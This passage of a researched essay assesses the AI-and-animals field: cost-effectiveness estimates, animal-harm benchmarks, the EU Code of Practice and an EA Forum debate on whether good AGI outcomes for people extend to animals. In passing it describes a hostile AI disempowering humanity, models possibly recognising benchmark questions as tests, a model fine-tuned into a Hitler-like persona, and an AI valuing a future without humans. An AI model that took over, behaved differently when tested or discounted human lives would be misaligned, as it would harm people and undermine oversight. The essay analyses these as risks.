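Li said many people at AI companies will consider animals as long as this does not conflict with a model's abilities, human safety or substantial profit. This concedes more than the tone of Li's reply suggests, because it is close to the limit Siobhan had described. That limit leaves room for useful changes to insecticide advice or menus, but much less for changes that would cost a large customer money.

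For numbers, Li pointed to an estimate by Dickens (2026), *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Dickens compared general work on that problem with work on making an aligned system care about animals, and assumed the following:

- Solving the animal problem would cost between 3 and 30 times less than solving alignment in general.
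- Each dollar spent on the animal problem would have between 1 and 10 times its direct effect, because it would draw more people and money into the field.
- The work matters only if someone solves alignment, with a probability of 12%, and if an aligned AI would not be good for animals anyway, with a probability of 30%.

If the two ranges are skewed towards high values in the usual way, their averages are about 12 and 4. The product is then 12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7, matching Dickens's estimate that a dollar makes 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on alignment. General alignment work also helps animals in some futures. When Dickens counted only benefits to animals, work aimed at animals came out 2.7 times better than general alignment work, with a 90% range from 0.34 to 7.9.

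Dickens's estimate is weak support for Sentient Futures. Dickens chose the field-building multiplier by intuition, and without it general alignment work becomes 1.5 times better for animals. Because the estimate assumes that field-building works, it can't be evidence that it does. The model also doesn't include cage-free campaigns or cultivated meat, the alternatives at issue, and Dickens took its results as a reason to prefer campaigning for a pause.

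Siobhan pointed out that the estimate did not specify what anyone would do, and asked for other successes like the EU Code. Li answered that there was "nothing as concrete", but mentioned conversations that had changed people's minds and an effort to include animals in safety rules for self-driving cars. Siobhan then questioned how a problem could be urgent if the response was mostly preparation. Preparation can make sense before a short window of opportunity, such as the EU consultation. But Li did not say which window comes next or when, and the argument depends on having some idea of both.

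A few days later, a fundraiser for animal charities who had done machine-learning research on alternative proteins published a survey of the field. The survey defended the field's aim and credited Li with bringing people together, but conceded that the field had put community-building before concrete projects, which had confused people. It proposed more benchmarks, ready-made wording on animals for AI companies' principles, and a watchdog to track how farms use AI.

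The survey's author thought Siobhan was wrong about what was possible in cultivated meat, because the industry has too little money, talent and data to build the necessary simulations and will have to wait for advances in better-funded sciences. A serious attempt would cost billions of dollars, compared with perhaps a couple of million for the AI×Animals projects. This is a good objection to Siobhan's alternative, which also didn't specify a company, an action or a number of animals. But it doesn't explain how AI×Animals work would help animals.

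### What the field has to show

In 2025 some people worried that the field was producing "buzz" without outputs. According to an essay written just before a Sentient Futures summit in London in 2026, this was less of a concern because the field now had several benchmarks and some research on training models. That work is still a long way from helping any animals.

*Road to AnimalHarmBench* (Kaņepājs and Li, 2025) describes the first benchmark to measure the risk that a language model's answers will lead to animals being harmed. Artūrs Kaņepājs and colleagues presented the benchmark in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing. At the time, getting AI companies to use it was "ongoing and future" work.

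Its successor came from Sentient Futures and Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small research group. Sentient Futures introduced it as an update in *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, and *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* calls it a major overhaul. The Inspect Evals documentation, which uses the current name, *ANIMA*, describes it as a separate benchmark with different questions, scoring and developers. Scores on the original and its successor can't be compared to see whether models have improved.

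The newer test gives a model everyday, policy and speculative scenarios, and another AI model grades the answers against up to 13 criteria. These include whether the answer mentions harm to animals when the question does not, and whether it suggests a kinder option that costs little more. Four smaller models from 2025 scored between 0.64 and 0.78 overall, where higher appears to be better. They nearly always avoided favouring some species over others, but seldom cited evidence about what animals can feel. In March 2026 the developers replaced five questions because models might recognise them as a test.

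A model can also give a kind answer and then behave differently. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight* presents a benchmark that tests whether AI agents consider animals while doing an unrelated task. The essay written before the London summit objected that success would achieve little, since bullfights harm a few thousand bulls and the egg industry harms far more animals. One reader replied that a system willing to book a bullfight unprompted probably doesn't care much about animals elsewhere. That may be true, but nobody in the exchange showed that better scores on bullfights lead to better treatment of hens.

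Both ANIMA and the travel benchmark are now in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests associated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Any developer can easily run them, but their inclusion does not mean that the institute or a company uses them to decide how a model should behave. When the Falcon Fund launched, its page stated that none of the leading AI companies had adopted an animal-harm benchmark. The best-known company commitment on animal welfare is a line in the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The accounts of the benchmarks do not attribute that line to them, and report no change to a deployed model.

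The EU Code is the clearest external result. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, published on 10 July 2025, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Sentient Futures lists the Code's mention of nonhuman welfare as a "policy win" among its achievements for the year. Anima International believes it played an "instrumental role", and the April survey credits Anima alone. *Digital minds in 2025* notes that people at both organisations, the philosopher Adrià Moret and others had recommended such wording during the consultations. Shared credit seems fairest, though none of these accounts includes the drafters' reasons.

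The Code's wording requires companies to do little about animal welfare. It names four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists nonhuman welfare separately, among examples that companies should draw on when they look for further risks. To count as systemic, a risk must also be specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, which would exclude much of the ordinary harm to animals that chatbots might encourage. A company could therefore consider animals, find no systemic risk and change nothing. A sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, simply repeats "non-human welfare" in its own list of examples.

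Li acknowledged that enforcing the provision would take much more work than the group could take on. Anima called the provision's effect on AI companies "genuinely uncertain". The Commission has since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply with the Act, but that does not establish whether any company has acted on the provision.

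## Does work on animals belong in AI safety?

From 23 to 29 March 2026, readers of the EA Forum debated the claim that "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals". The announcement defined "probably" as a 70% chance. The answer affects whether AI safety money and staff should go to projects like those of Sentient Futures. If the claim is true, ordinary alignment work may already do most of what is possible for animals, and separate projects would add little. If it is false, people could use an AI that is entirely safe for humans to keep factory farms running or to fill other planets with suffering wildlife.

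An earlier draft of the claim, in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, was about "other sentient beings". Tremlett (2026) explained in *AGI & Animals*, the thread that opened the week, that the final version named animals to signal that digital minds were not the main subject. The debate therefore focused on only half of what Sentient Futures works on.

### The vote

Readers voted by placing an icon on a slider from disagreement to agreement. The EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* page shows the final result as a picture, and its text doesn't give percentages or the number of voters. Commenting on the picture in April, Steven Rouk saw "a bit of a majority" for disagreement. He described clusters of votes around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap around "mostly agree", which suggests that few voters were confident the claim was true.

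Exact vote figures would not settle much, because voters answered different questions. The discussion thread left out the word "probably", and Tremlett deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined. One reader had warned that a slider makes no sense for a 70% threshold, since someone who puts the chance at 60% should simply disagree and someone at 80% should agree. Dickens, whose estimate was about 70%, wondered whether that meant voting in the exact middle. Jim Buhler chose "0% agree" without believing things would go badly for animals.

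Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings of the claim that if AGI goes well for people, it will go well for animals. The first is that whatever makes AGI go well for people also makes it go well for animals. The second is that animals do well in worlds where people do well, for whatever reason, which could be true just because rich societies give up factory farming. A funder can use only the first to judge whether alignment work helps animals, and would still need to know how much a separate animal project would add. One participant built a spreadsheet where users directly enter their estimate of the overlap between what helps people and what helps animals, along with how likely and how bad each outcome would be.

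### What happens to animals if people do well?

Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate whose team tests how AI models handle ethical questions, thought the claim was about 70% likely to be true but still wanted alignment work to include animals. Kankyoku considered even a 10% chance of disaster far too high to neglect. Kankyoku also argued that transformative AI will decide almost everything about animal welfare once it arrives, so animal advocates and AI safety researchers already share the goal of "making AI go well". Advocates cannot solve the technical problems, but they know how to pressure large companies into making promises. Kankyoku therefore proposed a trade: advocates would campaign for stronger safety commitments, and researchers would include animals in their plans and tests.

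Kankyoku also multiplied a 70% chance that AI goes well for people by a 70% chance that animals then do well, and got 49%, which is the chance that both do well. The total chance that animals do well could be higher, because they might also do well in some worlds where people lose control of AI.

Buhler's argument starts from those worlds. If a hostile AI killed or disempowered humanity, animal farming would presumably end, so work that prevents a takeover lets farming continue for at least a while longer. That work would be good for animals overall only if it improved wild animals' lives enough to outweigh the extra suffering on farms.

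Buhler considered four reasons to expect such an improvement and found none strong enough to presume:

- People might deliberately create large numbers of happy animals, but Buhler knew of nobody who defends this as a likely outcome.
- A hostile AI might wipe out wildlife as well, but preventing that helps wild animals only if their lives are worth living.
- People might learn to help wild animals on a large scale, but few people want to, and the attempts could backfire.
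- People might shrink wild populations by accident, which is good only if most wild lives are not worth living. One writer had leaned towards this view with 65% confidence. Buhler saw no more reason to believe 65% than 37%, which would reverse the verdict.

Buhler concluded that nobody should set priorities by assuming that AI safety is good or bad for animals. This is a strong reply to anyone who tells animal advocates that AI safety is sure to help their cause. It has less force against animal projects, because Buhler compares a world run by people with one run by a hostile AI, while those projects aim to change what happens to animals when people stay in charge.

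Buhler discussed pairing the two kinds of work, so that animal projects offset any harm that AI safety does to animals. The animal projects would have to be reliably good and large enough, and Buhler doubted that anyone could work out the right amount. Another participant, posting as Amrit, ended near Buhler's position, at 35–40% agreement. Amrit wanted to build ways of evaluating animal projects before expanding them, starting with models of how wildlife might spread to other planets and tools for checking whether an AI acts on its stated concern for animals.

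Many others expected factory farming to end in a good AI future. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok late to the debate* argued that people care about animals emotionally, and that animals would have plenty even with 1% of an extremely abundant economy. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, an essay that sides with the AI safety community, argued that it would be very surprising if the best design for a chair had to include a brain that can suffer, and nearly as surprising if the best way to make meat did. Its reason was that brains use energy and a meat factory doesn't need them.

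This shows that meat without suffering should eventually be cheaper to make, but not that people will be allowed to sell it or want to buy it. Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities made that objection in one of the 18 posts written for the week, and the organiser chose it as one of five for *Best of*. McKay argued that cultivated meat faces regulatory, political and consumer barriers as well as engineering ones. The chance of clearing every barrier can be low even if each looks passable. For example, with four independent barriers and a 70% chance of clearing each, the chance of clearing all four is only 24%.

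Wild animals are a harder case for the optimists, because no cheaper product can replace them. Simon Eckerström Liedholm of Wild Animal Initiative estimated that if people do well, there is about a 30% chance that animals do too. In his view, AGI is most likely to go well for people by adopting roughly the values of an average person today. Those values permit factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in nature. If they became locked in, people might carry ecosystems to other planets without considering what life is like for the animals in them. The number of suffering animals on Earth can only fall to zero, but people could seed an enormous number of planets with life.

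The 30% figure depends partly on how Eckerström Liedholm defines things going well. People need only be no worse off than now, while animals must be meaningfully better off and have good experiences that outweigh their bad ones. Because the bar is low for people and high for animals, a low figure is unsurprising. Someone who counted the end of factory farming as a success for animals could accept the same forecasts and give a much higher figure.

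Kankyoku could imagine a future in which most animals are farmed, but did not call it likely. Kankyoku also thought that people who settled other planets would be more likely to bring factory farms than nature. Amrit replied that nobody would keep a thousand cows on a starship to make cheese. If Amrit is right, safety researchers who want to help animals in the long run should worry less about a model's answers about chicken and more about whether they identify any problem with copying a rainforest.

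### Could concern for animals protect people?

Sentient Futures offers AI safety donors a reason to fund its work even if they don't care about animals. In its incubator request on Manifund, it argues that AI systems could learn that "moral consideration is contingent & instrumental", meaning that a being counts only if it belongs to the right group or is useful. An AI that learned to disregard pigs on those grounds might later disregard people, who will not belong to its group and may not be useful to it. Correcting the bias against animals and digital minds might therefore reduce the risk to humanity.

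Jaan Tallinn applies this idea more broadly and wants to fund "protective moralities", which are moral causes that might, "by symmetry", make advanced AI more likely to treat people well after they have lost direct control of it. Examples include mercy toward other species, freedom for individuals and territories, and fair allocation of resources. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving, suggests that the way people weigh animals' interests now may shape the norms, laws and training objectives that developers apply to AI.

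There is no reason to expect an AI to copy how people treat animals unless something in its training leads it to. There is some evidence that models absorb human attitudes to animals. Eckerström Liedholm cites a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues, which found that AI systems had inherited biases against certain species. The ANIMA results suggest that more recent models do better, and the essay from the AI safety side calls them remarkably favourable to animal welfare. Its author fears that this will change because, as AI agents make more decisions, customers may complain about pro-animal behaviour and companies may respond by training it out.

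It is less certain that a model would turn indifference to animals into a general rule. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on 90 statements about itself, such as that it had moved to Munich at 24 and owned a German Shepherd. The statements matched the life of Adolf Hitler, and the model began to act like him. A model can evidently infer a whole character from small clues, but those clues all matched one man. A model trained to ignore hens might infer that it is callous, or that it is an ordinary American who eats chicken and is kind to the neighbours. Billions of people are indifferent to farmed animals but treat each other decently.

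The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, because people belong to the group that their morality favours. An AI that learned "humans matter most" would keep people safe while neglecting pigs, but one that learned "my own kind matters most" might neglect both. Sentient Futures' argument works only if models could plausibly learn the second lesson or something like it. Its request lists as an assumption the idea that safety work focused only on humans endangers humans too, and gives no evidence about which lesson models learn.

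Training a model to care about animals would not necessarily make it treat people better, even if training it against animals makes it treat people worse. A direct test would train one copy of a model on concern for animals and another on unrelated text of similar length and tone, then compare how the copies treat people in situations that never mention animals. Researchers would repeat the comparison after further training. The request doesn't cite such an experiment. Related work appeared on the EA Forum in 2026. The Forum's *AI x Animals* page lists a benchmark for "generalized moral compassion" and a September post on how models' concern for animals drifts after fine-tuning.

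Kankyoku reported that after Anthropic added its line on animal welfare to Claude's principles, the next generation of models scored much higher on AnimalHarmBench. Kankyoku first credited the line, but after further research now thinks the better scores more likely come from Anthropic's general approach, which tries to give a model good values instead of making it an obedient tool. If so, concern spread from general ethics to animals, which is the opposite of what Sentient Futures needs, and the case for separate animal training is weaker.

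Kankyoku still favours some animal-specific training, because models may not apply their principles consistently. When Gu and colleagues tested four leading models in 2025, small changes in a question's format often reversed the models' preferences. That inconsistency is also a problem for the argument about protecting people, because if concern for animals disappears when the format changes, it is unlikely to carry over reliably to a different kind of being.

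An AI's concern for animals could also conflict with human interests. Eckerström Liedholm warned of a "tyranny of the tiny", a phrase from an earlier essay by Dearnaley. The sea holds so many copepods and other small creatures that an AI adding up everyone's welfare might treat human extinction as a minor loss. An ideal set of values may also be harder to instil than simple obedience, so pushing for it could make a catastrophe more likely. For these reasons Eckerström Liedholm prefers an open-ended guideline, like the line in Claude's principles, to a strict rule. That seems sensible, but it limits the protection, because if a mild concern for animals gives way to other goals, a mild concern for people could too.

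The essay's author judged a future with flourishing humans and almost no present-day animals to be at least 90% as good as one that included the animals. A reader from the AI safety side asked how people would feel if an AI made the same calculation about them, and judged a future of flourishing AIs without humans to be 90% as good and less risky. This question best illustrates why the argument remains appealing, since someone who expects to lose control of AI might want it to learn a principle that protects the weaker party. It doesn't show that training on animals would change the AI's answer.

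Some of the incubator's projects are AI safety work by any ordinary definition, whether or not work on animals is. Its spring 2026 round of 52 projects included a study of how humanity might lose control of AGI and a game in which AI models compete and cooperate under simulated tension between the United States and China. An AI safety donor could reasonably fund some of the projects but not others, such as the benchmark on bullfights.

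### Where AI safety funders and researchers place it

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million to replace the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017. The new fund focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance, along with field-building and forecasting that support them. It will also consider other areas, such as digital sentience, but expects these "to be a small minority of grants". It doesn't list animals among its examples.

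That isn't necessarily a judgement against animals, since EA Funds has a separate Animal Welfare Fund. But a project on how AI models treat animals could easily seem too technical for the Animal Welfare Fund and too far from catastrophic risk for the new fund. Sentient Futures' best chance with the new fund is probably work on digital minds or loss of control. Ryan Kidd's grant followed similar reasoning and paid only for the share of a conference's content that concerned digital minds. Tallinn is the clearest exception among the large AI safety donors, because he opened a funding round for animal welfare with a stated interest in AI.

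Individual researchers have been more visible than institutions. The "tentative attendees" that Li and Zoe L announced for the 2027 summit include Jan Leike of Anthropic and Richard Ren of the Center for AI Safety. The incubator says its mentors include people from MATS, RAND and LASR, as well as an incoming Anthropic fellow. Being on a guest list suggests that someone is interested in the subject or in meeting the other guests, but not that their employer supports the work or that they think AI safety money should pay for it. Mentoring is somewhat better evidence of support, because it takes weeks of effort on a particular project. If a company assigned paid staff to the problem, or used an animal benchmark to decide whether to release a model, that would be much stronger evidence.

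Few named critics from AI safety took part in the debate. The clearest case is Beth Barnes of METR, whose objections Kankyoku reported secondhand. Barnes worried that if animal advocates lobbied AI companies to train models on their values, every other interest group would do the same, and groups with more money and less altruistic aims would win. Kankyoku was persuaded by this and by the idea that a model might retain broad principles better than specific conclusions, much as children often abandon their parents' politics.

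The essay from the AI safety side is more sceptical about prioritising animals, calling the arguments for animal-focused work "pretty tenuous". Its author thinks risks to humans will probably matter more than anything specific to animals, but that such work might be neglected and easy enough to be worth doing, and doesn't call it a distraction. The author also says AI safety researchers already think carefully about animals. One reader replied that, in public, these researchers routinely dismiss the issue by saying an aligned AI will care about animals because some humans do. The reader thought this argument was probably correct, but far too shallow for what is at stake.
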